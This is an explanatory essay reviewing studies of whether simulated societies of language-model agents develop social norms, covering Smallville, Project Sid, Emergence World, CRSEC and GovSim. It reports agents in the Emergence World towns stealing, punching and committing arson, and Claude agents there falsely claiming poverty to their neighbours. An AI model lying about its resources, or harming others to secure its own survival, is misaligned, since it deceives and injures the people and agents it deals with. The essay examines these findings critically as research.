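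Isabella spent the day before the party inviting people, gathering materials and decorating the café. Maria agreed to help her and that night asked Klaus to come along, and he did. Five of the 12 invited agents turned up. The researchers then interviewed the seven who had stayed away. Three cited conflicts, including the painter Rajiv Patel, who was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. The agents' memories were evidently patchy. In one interview Tom Moreno, another resident, was unsure whether there was a party at all, but remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella there.

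### What the party needed

The party could have failed at any of several steps. Isabella had to act on her intention and remember to invite people, and the guests had to remember the invitation, decide to go and arrive at the right time. In a conventional game, a developer would have scripted all this for each character. Here, a single sentence about Isabella was enough to start the process, which was an achievement in 2023. Joon Sung Park, the paper's first author, said in Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), "We didn't design anything at a societal level."

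The researchers gave Isabella the wish to hold the party, along with the place, date and hours, and they gave Maria the crush that led her to invite Klaus. The agents then passed the invitation, a piece of information, to one another. An agent that heard about it learned that a party was planned for the 14th, but did not learn what behaviour the other agents approved of.

Itkin's much simpler model supports this reading. Itkin asked DeepSeek, another language model, to decide in various situations whether a character would pass on the invitation and whether it would attend. From the answers, Itkin estimated the probability of telling an acquaintance, which rises with the strength of the tie, and the probability of attending. A program then applied these probabilities to 25 characters in an assumed network of acquaintances, with no step for observing reactions or learning rules. When each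 character had about six acquaintances, the news reached an average of 11.4 characters and 4.5 attended, compared with 13 and 5 in Smallville.

The match is less close than it looks, because Itkin did not have the town's real network and the result depends heavily on the assumed one. When each agent had four acquaintances, the news reached about 7 agents, and when each had ten, it reached about 19. The fitted probabilities also come from a language model, so they reflect some of its prior knowledge about parties. Still, ordinary word of mouth can produce numbers of this size without anyone learning a norm.

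The agents also started with knowledge of how to behave at a party. They decorated the café, asked each other out and arrived when the doors opened, but none of them had ever been to a party in Smallville or seen anyone there react to a guest who misbehaved. Park's explanation of the group behaviour also suggests that the agents had their social conduct from the start. He told Stanford HAI that believable individuals should collectively behave like humans, and that the surprise was being able to create such individuals at all.

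In a later experiment, *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the town with a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ran three pairs of simulations. In one simulation of each pair, the agents read a newspaper article about swine flu on the night before the party. The article gave figures for hospitalisations and deaths and mentioned that people without symptoms might be infectious, but gave no advice about gatherings. On average, only 1.33 of these agents came to the café, fewer than in the simulations without the article, and the agents explained in interviews that they were avoiding infection. In an extra run with an article about type 2 diabetes, they did not withdraw. An observer who saw only the nearly empty café might have inferred a rule against parties, but the agents were responding to the flu article and to information already in the model that flu is contagious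 and diabetes is not.

Attendance after the flu article also varied substantially from run to run, and the original result comes from only one town. Small choices in the software also matter. The original program decided whether two agents would talk by asking the model a yes-or-no question, which Choi and colleagues found was overly sensitive to minor changes in the prompt. They replaced it with a score that the harness turns into a probability. News in Smallville spreads through conversation, so the wording of the original question probably affected the figure of 13. Choi and colleagues also noticed that when the model gave an unusable reply, the program often fell back on a fixed default such as visiting the park, so frequent park visits may simply reflect failed prompts.

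The best evidence of a norm about invitations in Smallville would be how others responded to the four agents who said they were interested in the party but did not come. Other residents might have complained, or Isabella might not have invited them to her next party. Park and colleagues asked the absentees for their reasons but do not report how anyone treated them, and the simulation ended too soon for a second party.

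### Lunch at the bar and the occupied bathroom

Some of the errors that Park and colleagues report looked rather like local customs. At first many agents had lunch at the café. Once some of them learned of a nearby bar, they went there instead, although the researchers had meant it for evenings. Park and colleagues think the model found it harder to pick the most typical place for lunch as the list of known places grew.

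Excessive courtesy was more widespread. Mei often greeted her husband formally, asked politely about his day and ended by telling him it had been good talking to him. The researchers suspect this came from instruction tuning, which trains a model to give socially acceptable answers. All the agents ran on the same model, so they shared the tendency without having to learn it from each other.

Isabella's case comes closest to social influence. Other agents kept suggesting additions to her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. She rarely refused, even when the ideas did not suit her character, and she later told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. Her conversations seem to have changed how she described herself, though the researchers again blame instruction tuning for making agents too cooperative. But nobody disapproved of her earlier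 tastes, and there is no sign that residents expected one another to like Shakespeare.

In the most telling errors, some agents walked into the college dorm's one-person bathroom while somebody else was inside. They assumed that it had room for several people, as dorm bathrooms usually do. The shops closed at around 5 p.m., but a few agents occasionally went in later. Park and colleagues attribute both errors to local norms that are hard to convey in language and had not reached the agents.

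At the party, an agent that had learned local norms and an agent with only prior knowledge would have behaved alike, because what people generally do at parties was also right in Smallville. In the dorm, what people generally do was wrong, so the two kinds of agent would eventually have behaved differently. The agents that intruded acted as agents with only prior knowledge would. Unlike the party, this provides some evidence about whether agents learned local norms, but the evidence is thin because the paper does not report how often this happened or whether the same agent did it again after finding someone inside.

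The intruders failed to work out that, in this building, one person inside was enough to put the bathroom off limits. The model evidently knew how to treat an occupied bathroom. When asked in the first evaluation, "The bathroom is occupied. What would you do?", Klaus answered that he would wait a few minutes and then perhaps take a shower elsewhere. But the interviewer had already told him that the bathroom was occupied, while agents in the dorm had to infer it themselves.

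An agent that walked into the occupied one-person bathroom had almost no way to learn that this broke a rule. The agent already inside ran on the same model and knew the room by the same misleading name, "dorm bathroom", so it probably saw no reason to object. The game did not lock the door either. The rule existed only in the researchers' plan of the town, and no established residents followed it or scolded those who broke it. The failure therefore does not show that generative agents cannot learn a norm that a group enforces.

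Even a scolding might not have helped much. It would have entered the memory stream, and the harness could have retrieved it when the agent next planned or reacted to something. But the example location prompt that Park and colleagues print contains a general summary of the agent, its current position, the names of the places it knows and the planned action, with no slot for memories about those places. A complaint about the bathroom would have had to influence the choice indirectly, by changing the agent's plan or its reaction to seeing someone inside.

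Park and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, which is to call the room a "one-person bathroom" instead of a "dorm bathroom" so that its description implies the rule. They do not report trying it, but it would probably work, because the new name would lead the model to draw on what it learned about single bathrooms in training. This is a sensible fix for a game, but it would defeat the purpose of testing whether agents pick up norms, since the researchers would be telling the agent what it was supposed to find out. It could still serve as a stated-norm control, to check that agents wait outside once they have been told the rule. To test learning, researchers could keep the old name, add dorm residents who have been told the rule and protest when someone barges in, and then check whether the intruder knocks the next time.

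## Larger and longer-running agent societies

Smallville had 25 residents and ran for two days, which left little time for anyone to break a rule and for others to react. Two companies have since run larger or longer simulations. In 2024 Altera put hundreds of agents into the video game Minecraft, and in 2026 Emergence AI ran five towns of ten agents for up to 15 days each.

### Minecraft villages that divide up the work

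Altera's technical report, *Project Sid* (2024), covers groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and build with blocks. The game runs in real time and does not pause while an agent decides what to do. Altera therefore gave each agent ten modules that run in parallel, including memory, goal-setting, speech and action. These modules can contradict one another. For example, when a neighbour asks for a pickaxe, the speech module may produce "Sure thing!" while the action module sends the agent off exploring. To prevent this, a central controller receives a filtered summary from the modules, makes the main decisions and passes them on to speech and action.

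The social awareness module infers how others feel and what they are trying to do. In one test, a character called Lila sent an agent friendly messages, then annoyed ones, then friendly ones again. The agent's impression of Lila followed these changes only with the module. An agent has to notice disapproval before it can learn a norm from it. But the experimenters chose Lila's moods, so the agent never had to work out which behaviour had annoyed her.

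Altera studied the division of labour by placing 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes. All had the same personality and the same goal of surviving and creating an efficient community. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the harness showed the model what the other agents were doing and asked whether to change the agent's current subgoal. Afterwards, GPT-4o assigned each agent a role, such as farmer, miner, engineer, guard or blacksmith, based on its successive subgoals. Most agents kept their roles and acted on them. For example, farmers gathered seeds and guards made fences.

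Altera then removed the social awareness module in a test called an ablation. The agents' roles became much more alike and kept changing. This is good evidence that the agents had influenced one another, because the same model did not divide up the work when it lacked information about the others. But the agents needed only that information to divide up the work. An agent that sees nine farmers may sensibly go mining whether or not anyone would object to a tenth farmer, and Altera reports no reactions to agents that neglected their roles.

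Some of the pattern also came from the prompt. It instructed the model to keep its current subgoal unless the agent had achieved it, which favours stable roles, and it ruled out one trade ("Do NOT choose to be a builder"). When Altera changed the village's goal to creating a military society, some agents became scouts and strategists, while in an artistic village some became curators and collectors. Only the goal differed between the villages, and the model had already learned from training which roles an army or an art scene needs.

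### A tax law and its opponents

Altera's second experiment was about obeying rules. It ran for 20 minutes with 25 ordinary citizens, three "influencers" and an election manager. Every two minutes the citizens received a signal to put part of their belongings into a community chest within 20 seconds. A written constitution, which Altera gave to the agents, set the share at 20%.

Altera also wrote the influencers' opinions into their prompts. Thorin, a warrior and community leader, thought a 20% tax was far too high and wanted 5–10%. Lira, a miner, appeared in the opposite version of the experiment and wanted at least 25%. After five minutes, the citizens and influencers commented on the constitution. The election manager turned their comments into amendments, and the citizens voted on them. Every agent received the revised text at the ten-minute mark, and five more rounds of tax followed.

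Altera ran four simulations with anti-tax influencers and four with pro-tax influencers. Before the tax law was amended, citizens paid about 20% on average, whatever the influencers told them. In one anti-tax run, the amended law lowered the rate to 5–10% and average payments fell to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose.

In a control condition, the debate took place but Altera left the constitution unchanged, and payments did not change. The influencers had swayed the citizens' opinions and votes, but what the citizens paid depended on the written law. The experiment therefore resembles a stated-norm control, because the citizens never had to work out the rule from their neighbours' conduct.

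No agent had the job of punishing tax evaders. Altera left out police because they would have made the simulation more complicated, although an agent with the role of guard chose to stand by the chests in several runs. In another ablation, Altera removed the social, goal and grounding modules together. Payments then rose after the vote with either kind of influencer, so at least one of the missing modules affected the result, but we cannot tell which because all three were removed at once.

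### A seeded religion

For its study of culture, Altera ran 500 agents for two and a half hours. About 200 began in six towns and the rest in the countryside between them. All but 20 had randomly generated personalities. Those 20 were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion devoted to the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and they all started in the town of Meadowbrook. Their prompts made them determined to convert as many other agents as possible.

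Altera counted an agent as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups were still growing after two hours, and the religion reached new areas as priests and converts travelled.

These definitions made growth in the numbers almost inevitable. An agent could go from indirect to direct convert but not back, and a resident who asked a priest to stop talking about the Spaghetti Monster would have counted as a direct convert. The counts show that a topic spread through conversation, much as news of the Valentine's Day party did, but not that converts lived differently or expected anything of one another.

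Altera also tracked "memes", its term for recurring topics, such as dancing or meditation, that a language model picked out of the agents' goals. Agents in Woodhaven often talked about ecology, while pranks were popular in Clearwater. Differences between towns are more interesting than agreement within one, because all the agents shared the same kind of prior knowledge. However, the agents' prompts gave each town's name and landscape, and Woodhaven was in a forest, so a model may well bring up ecology there without any influence from other agents. Clearwater's pranks are harder to explain this way. Altera could have tested this explanation by swapping the names and running the world again, but its results on culture come from a single run. It did not analyse its worlds of more than 1,000 agents, because they overloaded the game server and left some agents unresponsive.

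Altera acknowledges that its agents cannot show how a society would invent democracy or money from scratch, because they run on models trained on human knowledge.

### Five towns under the same laws

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns set up by Emergence AI, a company that develops software for running AI agents. The towns had fewer agents and ran for much longer, and the company gave the agents a motive for crime. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues work for the company and are presenting its own platform, so their conclusions need checking against the numbers they publish.

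Four of the towns each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four. All five towns had the same ten characters, roles and laws. Agents constantly lost energy and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. Agents could earn more by persuading peers to vote for their achievements, or they could steal credits.

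The agents were given the law rather than having to discover it. Their prompts described theft as illegal and physical violence as criminal, and the arson tool's description described arson as an extreme criminal act. But the same texts offered reasons to break the law. The prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain influence, one of an agent's four needs, and the arson tool was for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

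The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the rest come from Akkil and colleagues. A crime here is a successful punch, theft or act of arson.

| Town | Crimes | Alive at the end (of 10) | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | 12 |
| Grok | 183 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 |

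The Grok and GPT towns both collapsed early, but for different reasons. On the first day in the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, who immediately hit back. Just over an hour later, a third agent robbed Anchor. Retaliation continued, and within about four days everyone was dead. The GPT agents hardly fought, but they neglected to keep up their energy and died within a week without casting a vote. Their low crime figure is therefore poor evidence that they respected the law. The Gemini town had by far the most crime, and none of its residents died.

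The Claude town's clean record also needs qualifying. Akkil and colleagues compared agents' statements with the record of credits and confirmed 18 false claims of poverty there, more than in any other town. Typically an agent announced that it had no credits and would soon shut down, while it still had some to spend. (A lie told to five neighbours counts as five, so there were far fewer separate episodes.)

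The researchers' instructions also shaped some of the town's lawmaking. On the first day an agent called Flora proposed a tax on inactivity, which the others approved. The researchers had written in Flora's role description that the economy should "punish inaction and reward impact", and had told Flora to push for taxes and penalties.

The company ran each town several times and reports the same general outcome each time, although it publishes detailed figures for only one run of each. If the outcomes were that consistent, the large differences between the four single-model towns probably come from the models, since little else differed. These differences are therefore evidence about the dispositions agents started with, which interaction may then have amplified, but they provide little evidence about whether agents learned norms in the towns.

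### Whether the Claude agents learned to steal

The mixed town is a more useful comparison because it put the same models in a different community. Two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, lived there with three Gemini agents, three Grok agents and two GPT agents. According to Emergence AI, Claude agents that had been peaceful among themselves "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. The company's explanation is that even a well-behaved agent may pick up harmful norms from those around it when it has to compete with them or stay alive.

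The evidence for this is a single quarrel between two agents, Kade and Flora. Akkil and colleagues report that Lovely committed no violations and that Kade committed three in 4,122 actions, all against Flora, which ran on Gemini in this town. Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and the public library. On the tenth day Kade confronted Flora with a list of the fires and then stole Flora's credits twice. The researchers count the confrontation as intimidation.

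Kade robbed only Flora, the agent that had burned down its home, which looks more like retaliation than a sign that Kade had learned theft was acceptable in this town. If it had learned that, it could have robbed anyone. A law-abiding villager might also rob an arsonist in retaliation without changing their mind about theft. Kade's complaint also mentioned the library, so it may partly have been punishing Flora on the town's behalf, which would make it a rough enforcer of the rule against arson.

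Survival pressure is another possible explanation, since credits buy energy and seven of the ten residents died during the run. Kade's choice of victim suggests revenge, but an agent short of credits might also prefer to rob an enemy. The company has released its logs, so other researchers could check how many credits Kade had at the time.

It is also doubtful that the town had a norm of theft or violence for Kade to learn. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that Akkil and colleagues attribute to individual agents, and the other eight committed 21 between them. (The announcement's total for the same town is 352, and the paper gives both 28 and 56 as the number of Flora's fires, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

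The residents eventually voted to remove both offenders. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports a vote of four to one, with Mira casting the decisive vote for its own removal. This expulsion is the clearest group sanction in any of the five towns, and it targeted the agents responsible for most of the crime. If Kade had been adapting to the norm its neighbours enforced, it should have become less inclined to break the law.

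Akkil and colleagues describe the majority in the mixed town inconsistently. They call it a "low-violation majority" when they explain why Grok agents behaved better there, and a "high-violation majority" when they praise the Claude pair's research and monument-building. Their own counts support the first description.

The contrast with Kade's behaviour in the Claude town is also weaker than it appears. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions there. If its rate had been 3 violations per 4,122 actions in both towns, it would have committed about 1.3 violations in the Claude town on average, and none about a quarter of the time, assuming each action carried an independent risk. The other nine Claude agents in that town also committed no violations, so the difference between the towns may well be real. But nobody in the Claude town burned down anyone's home, so Kade had no comparable reason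 to retaliate.

The contrast is much larger for the Grok agents. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town, but only 0.4% (10 of 2,277) in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues think the norms of the surrounding population restrained them. This is possible, but calmer neighbours also give an agent less to retaliate against, and retaliation drove much of the violence in the Grok town.

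The comparison also mixes different roles. The Grok town's average covers all ten characters, but only the scientist, the engineer and the intelligence specialist ran on Grok in the mixed town. Violation rates can vary widely among agents on the same model, from 0.6% to 7.8% for the three Gemini agents in the mixed town. A fair test would compare each character in the mixed town with the same character in the Grok town, over many runs.

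Akkil and colleagues describe all these patterns as illustrations of what the platform can reveal, not as causal findings. To test the claim about Claude directly, researchers could place Kade in many separate towns whose established residents either tolerate theft or punish it. They would make sure that Kade had enough credits and that nobody attacked it, then check whether it robbed a stranger more often in the tolerant towns.

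### Agents outside the laboratory

In June 2026, Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in northern California, offered its participants personal AI agents. The agents could read the calendar, sign their owners up for events and suggest people to meet, so real people had a stake in what they did. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that 239 agents took part and produced 147 introductions that both people accepted. A participant built a forum for the agents, where they published 469 posts and worked on a constitution.

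In a plan published before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda (2026) predicted that within a week agents would develop local conventions for introducing themselves, negotiating schedules and giving credit. The organisers' later account does not measure whether this happened, but it describes agents using up the village's shared computing credits on behalf of their owners, a problem that a norm of restraint might have prevented.

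Agents on the forum had at least one dispute about acceptable conduct. Huxiu reports that an agent called PoolParty proposed packaging and selling the forum's discussions. Other agents objected that this would turn a community conversation into a product, and the argument went on for several rounds. However, each agent represented a person, and about twenty residents had written policies for how their agents should negotiate. The objections could as easily have reflected the owners' wishes, or the familiar human view that people should not sell private conversations, as a norm the agents had developed.

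Researchers have measured more on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. *MoltNet* (2026) used automated clustering to look for typical kinds of post in the site's communities, and found recurring patterns in most of them. It also examined reactions to a wave of machine-readable posts that had flooded some communities. Agents discussed these posts in 60 communities that had not been flooded, and complained about them in 30 of these. The complaints look like third-party disapproval, but the language models were presumably trained on many human complaints about spam.

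In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied how agents respond when others post instructions. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), a later study of the site, they analysed 39,026 posts, about 18% of which contained language urging action. Risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that warned or corrected the poster. Manik and Wang see this as a sign of emerging social regulation. But developers train models to warn people about risky instructions, so an agent might post the same warning before seeing how anyone else on Moltbook behaved.

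Showing that the warnings worked as sanctions would require evidence that agents changed their conduct after receiving them. Manik and Wang recommend that future work follow agents over time and record what they do outside the forum, neither of which their study did. Shared patterns on Moltbook may also have a single human source. *Form Without Function* cites a study of 19,802 posts that found coordinated networks of bots.

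### What size and duration add

With more agents, one world can hold several communities, and their customs can differ. But agents in the same world can influence one another, and Altera's could even travel between towns, so adding agents does not replace running the simulation again.

More time gives agents a chance to break rules and to remember who broke them. The residents of the mixed town could expel Flora and Mira only because they had lived through many fires. But violations can appear in much less than two weeks. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the Grok agents were fighting within hours, although the researchers attribute the crimes to the long time that agents had to develop distinct personalities.

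Longer runs also make causes harder to separate. By the time it robbed Flora, Kade had ten days of memories, a burned home, a need for credits and neighbours running on three other models. The towns received real news and weather as well, and Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in such a world cannot be cleanly traced to any single feedback loop inside it. Altera's 20-minute tax experiment shows more clearly what changed the agents' conduct, because Altera repeated it and varied whether the vote could change the law.

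## Simulations designed to produce norms

Anything that resembled a norm in the open sandboxes was a by-product. Other researchers have built simulations to produce norms or cooperation, and they often succeed. But their designs also supply much of what the agents would otherwise have to learn, for example through prompts about norms or payoffs that favour restraint.

### A smoking ban in Hobbs Cafe

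In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) describe CRSEC, an extension of the Smallville software and the most direct attempt to produce norms. They expected agents representing different people to clash as people do, and they doubted that a model's prior knowledge of norms, which is weak on culture-specific ones, would settle the clashes. CRSEC is named after its four modules: Creation and Representation, Spreading, Evaluation, and Compliance.

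Ten agents spent two simulated days in Hobbs Cafe. Their descriptions gave them conflicting views on smoking, noise and tipping. Three were "norm entrepreneurs", who campaign for standards of behaviour, and the other seven were "ordinary agents", who started without norms of their own.

The ban on indoor smoking passes from Abigail Chen, a community volunteer and one of the entrepreneurs, to a smoker called Carlos Gomez. Abigail's description includes her opposition to smoking indoors. At the start, the creation module prompts the model to write five café norms that fit this description and stores them in her personal database. Each record contains the norm in words, its importance from 1 to 100, and a label, either "descriptive" (what people usually do) or "injunctive" (what they ought to do). Two yes/no fields record whether the norm is active and whether it is valid.

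At 9:00 on the first morning, Carlos lights a cigarette in the café. Tamara Taylor, who is pregnant and sensitive to smoke, tells him about the harm it does. He apologises and puts the cigarette out, but 12 minutes later he is smoking there again. This time Abigail notices. The spreading module prompts the model to compare what she sees with her stored norms and, if they conflict, to decide whether to speak up. The prompt also includes the instruction that an entrepreneur "SHOULD start a conversation". Abigail tells Carlos that smoking in the café is strictly prohibited.

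The harness then processes the conversation for Carlos by prompting the model to identify the conflict, judge whether a norm is needed to prevent it from happening again, and write that norm down. The evaluation module checks whether the norm matches the conversation, whether Carlos already has it, whether its label is right, and whether it contradicts any norm he holds. "No smoking indoors" passes at 9:17 and becomes one of his norms. From then on, the compliance module includes it in the prompts for his plans and actions, and instructs the model to make plans that align with it. On the second day, Carlos goes outside to smoke, and he reminds another smoker, Sam Moore, of the rule when Sam breaks it.

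### Instructions to find and obey norms

A prompt carried out each step between the reproach and Carlos's new plan, although from outside the result looks like norm pickup. Carlos met disapproval twice, changed his behaviour against his own inclination and began to enforce the rule himself. But the harness prompted the model to consider whether a complaint might reflect a general rule, and then to connect that rule with his plans for the next day, so Carlos did not have to do either unprompted. Ren and colleagues meant the compliance module to raise awareness and leave agents free to disobey, but a request for a plan that fits the norms leaves little room for disobedience.

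The four checks also made Carlos easier to persuade than he appears, because none of them uses his character description, which contains his love of smoking. The last check compares a new norm only with stored norms, and he had none when the simulation began. Once the ban was in his database, that check would have rejected a norm in favour of smoking indoors.

Worse, the prompts contain examples of all three norms whose emergence Ren and colleagues report: no smoking indoors, being quiet in public and tipping after meals. The example in the creation prompt is a ban on smoking indoors, with an importance of 100. The prompt that checks for duplicates lists "Use your indoor voice to keep noise levels down", and the planning prompt includes "have a lunch and tip after eating" as a sample entry.

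*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes this kind of design as a promising way to make agents behave well, but points out that it studies "the norms we put in". Such a design cannot show which norms groups of language models would produce without it.

### The same three norms every time

Ren and colleagues ran the simulation five times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each run took about a week and cost more than $500. They counted conflicts and norm-related conversations, and measured the share of agents that had stored each norm and the share that followed it in their plans and actions. All three norms became established in every run. By the end of the second day, every agent had stored and was following the rules on smoking and noise, while tipping was not established until then. Conflicts surged at first and then almost disappeared.

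Agents accepted norms faster than they obeyed them, even with the compliance prompts in place. More than 70% had stored all three norms within a quarter of a day, but the same share took nearly three-quarters of a day to change their behaviour, and longer for tipping.

Ren and colleagues present the perfect record as their main finding, but its uniformity casts some doubt on whether the group arrived at its own norms. One of Anagnou and Salge's tests for a norm is to run a system many times under similar conditions and see whether it settles on different outcomes, because real norms are partly arbitrary. Tipping should have been the most likely to vary, since five agents began in favour and five against. But two of the three entrepreneurs were in favour, and tipping won all five times, which Ren and colleagues credit to the entrepreneurs. Giving the anti-tipping side two entrepreneurs would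 show how far the result depends on who campaigns.

A fourth norm, "maintain a healthy environment", also appeared in every run, although no description or starting norm mentioned it. It may have been a generalisation of the smoking ban, because the harness periodically prompts the model to merge related norms into broader ones. A language model would readily produce a phrase like this in response.

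To evaluate the architecture, 30 people each watched a replay of one agent's two days and rated how far they agreed with the model's output at each step, given its input. The average rating was 5.63 out of 7. Creating norms scored highest, at 6.44, followed by planning in line with them, at 6.43. Identifying norms in observed behaviour scored only 5.13, partly because the model tended to repeat an agent's thoughts instead of extracting a rule from them. This step most resembles learning from others' conduct, and the weakness may be more general, since Li and colleagues found that models facing unfamiliar norms learned from their own violations but not from other agents' behaviour. The other ratings show that the modules worked, but they don't measure how agents acquired their norms, because a plan that follows a stored norm deserves a high score whatever the norm's origin.

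CRSEC shows that an architecture can spread rules from three agents to ten through conversation, and change the conduct even of agents whose descriptions incline them the other way. That is useful to a designer who wants agents to stop quarrelling. Whether agents without the modules would have learned the same rules is unknown, because Ren and colleagues report no run without them. Carlos's relapse after Tamara's complaint is a small hint that an ordinary reproach might not be enough. Anagnou and Salge warn of this pattern, in which an agent apologises and promises to change but acts as before. One smoker on one morning proves little, though. The missing comparison would put the same ten characters in the same café with the plain Smallville software. A further version could keep the modules and replace the smoking ban with an arbitrary rule that appears in none of the prompts, such as no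 hats at the table.

### Punishing the punishers

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapts Axelrod's norms game, in which agents inherit boldness and vengefulness, to language models. Seven GPT-4 agents take a test on which an honest agent scores about 50 points and a cheat about 30 more. The cheating then becomes public, and the agents take turns discussing it. During the discussion, an agent can give up 20 points to take 90 from another. These amounts are ten times Axelrod's, but the listed payoffs leave out the loss to bystanders.

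The researchers described the two traits in each agent's prompt, scored each trait out of seven, and compared groups with high and low scores in ten repeats. Agents punished most when both scores were high. This mainly confirms that GPT-4 acts according to the character described in its prompt. An agent described there as vengeful has not learned its readiness to punish from the group.

Horiguchi and colleagues also report that the agents formed metanorms, punishing those who let cheating pass, and the survey by Plaat and colleagues repeats the claim. But the rounds described in the original paper went almost the opposite way. In two of the ten repeats with bold and vengeful agents, nearly everyone cheated, and the others punished the agents that had punished cheating, judging that they had disrupted order. In two more repeats, a cheat retaliated against an honest agent that had punished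 another cheat. Axelrod's metanorm supports enforcement, whereas these agents punished it and so protected cheating. This is conceivably the beginning of a norm against punishing, but a single discussion of at most 21 turns is too short to show whether it would last.

In a second experiment, the agents' boldness and vengefulness evolved over 40 rounds. After each round, the top two scorers left two copies each, the middle three left one each, and one agent's boldness or vengefulness changed at random. The group drifted toward moderate levels of both traits, but selection can change a population without any agent learning.

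A third experiment replaced the numbers with personalities of about ten words, which the model wrote and rephrased from one generation to the next. In one of five trials many of the agents became cheats, while in two others cheating soon disappeared. CRSEC's runs lacked this variety, which suggests that GPT-4's prior knowledge did not determine a single outcome. However, some of the variety came from differences in the initial pool of personalities, and behaviour again spread through selection, whereas a norm would spread through learning.

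### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation that has no norm-handling modules and whose instructions are meant to favour neither greed nor cooperation. In one scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, then the catches become public and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

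If each agent takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 double to 100, so they can repeat this every month and collect 120 tons each over a year. If each takes 20 tons, the lake is empty after one month and each agent gets only those 20 tons. Many models did roughly that. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53%), Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

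When Piatti and colleagues removed conversation for the four best models, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one, and the researchers describe such limits as norms. But the agents could have reached the same agreement by calculation alone. An agent that predicts overfishing will empty the lake has reason to propose 10 tons each, and the others have reason to accept, whether or not anyone would disapprove of a larger catch.

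Several results favour this simpler explanation. Piatti and colleagues tested each model on the skills the task requires. How often a model chose a sustainable catch when tested alone accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. In another condition, they added one sentence to the agents' memories, stating the catch per agent above which stocks would fall, and survival time rose by an average of four months. The sentence supplied a number that the weaker models apparently failed to work out, and contained nothing about approval or disapproval.

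Sanctions also played little visible part. Only 1% of what the agents said fell into the category for punishment and excuses, although the 54% classed as negotiation may include some criticism, since that category covers expressions of disagreement.

One of the GovSim experiments comes close to a newcomer test. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a sustainable pattern before a fifth joined them. The newcomer had not seen the earlier months and was instructed to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and catches became much less equal. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after discussions with the others. It may have learned what they would tolerate, but they could also explain the limit to it, and an agent that wants to profit for a whole year has its own reasons to leave some fish in the lake. In a harder test,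 the original four would follow a rule that does not help preserve the fish stock, and they would not be allowed to explain it to the newcomer.

### Choosing a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) give agents an explicit way to sanction one another. Seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and can put any number of them into a common pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally among the members. With all seven in one group, each contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens (1.6 / 7) to its contributor. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each agent earns more by holding back.

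Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group without sanctions and a group whose members can reward and punish one another. Rewarding a member costs one token and gives that member one, while punishing a member costs one token and takes three from them. The design is based on an earlier experiment with people, in which participants gradually moved to the group with sanctions and contributed almost everything.

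| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama matched the human contributions with hardly any punishment. GPT-4o used almost none, and all of its agents gave more than 5 tokens. The possibility of punishment might have been enough to keep the agents contributing, but it is at least as likely that the models were cooperative from the start. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues infer an inherent cooperative tendency, because the prompts contain no cooperative goals.

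The differences between models also point to training, since all the models had the same rules, yet o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, drifted toward giving nothing. The prompts also introduce the task as "a public goods game", the name of a standard experiment with a large literature. Agents in defecting groups appealed to Nash equilibrium, a textbook concept for situations where no player gains by changing strategy alone, far more often than agents in cooperative groups did. These stated reasons may not be the real ones, but they seem to draw on knowledge of game theory from outside the simulation. However, the pattern persisted under changed payoffs and a prompt written as a story, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried on Llama and o1-mini.

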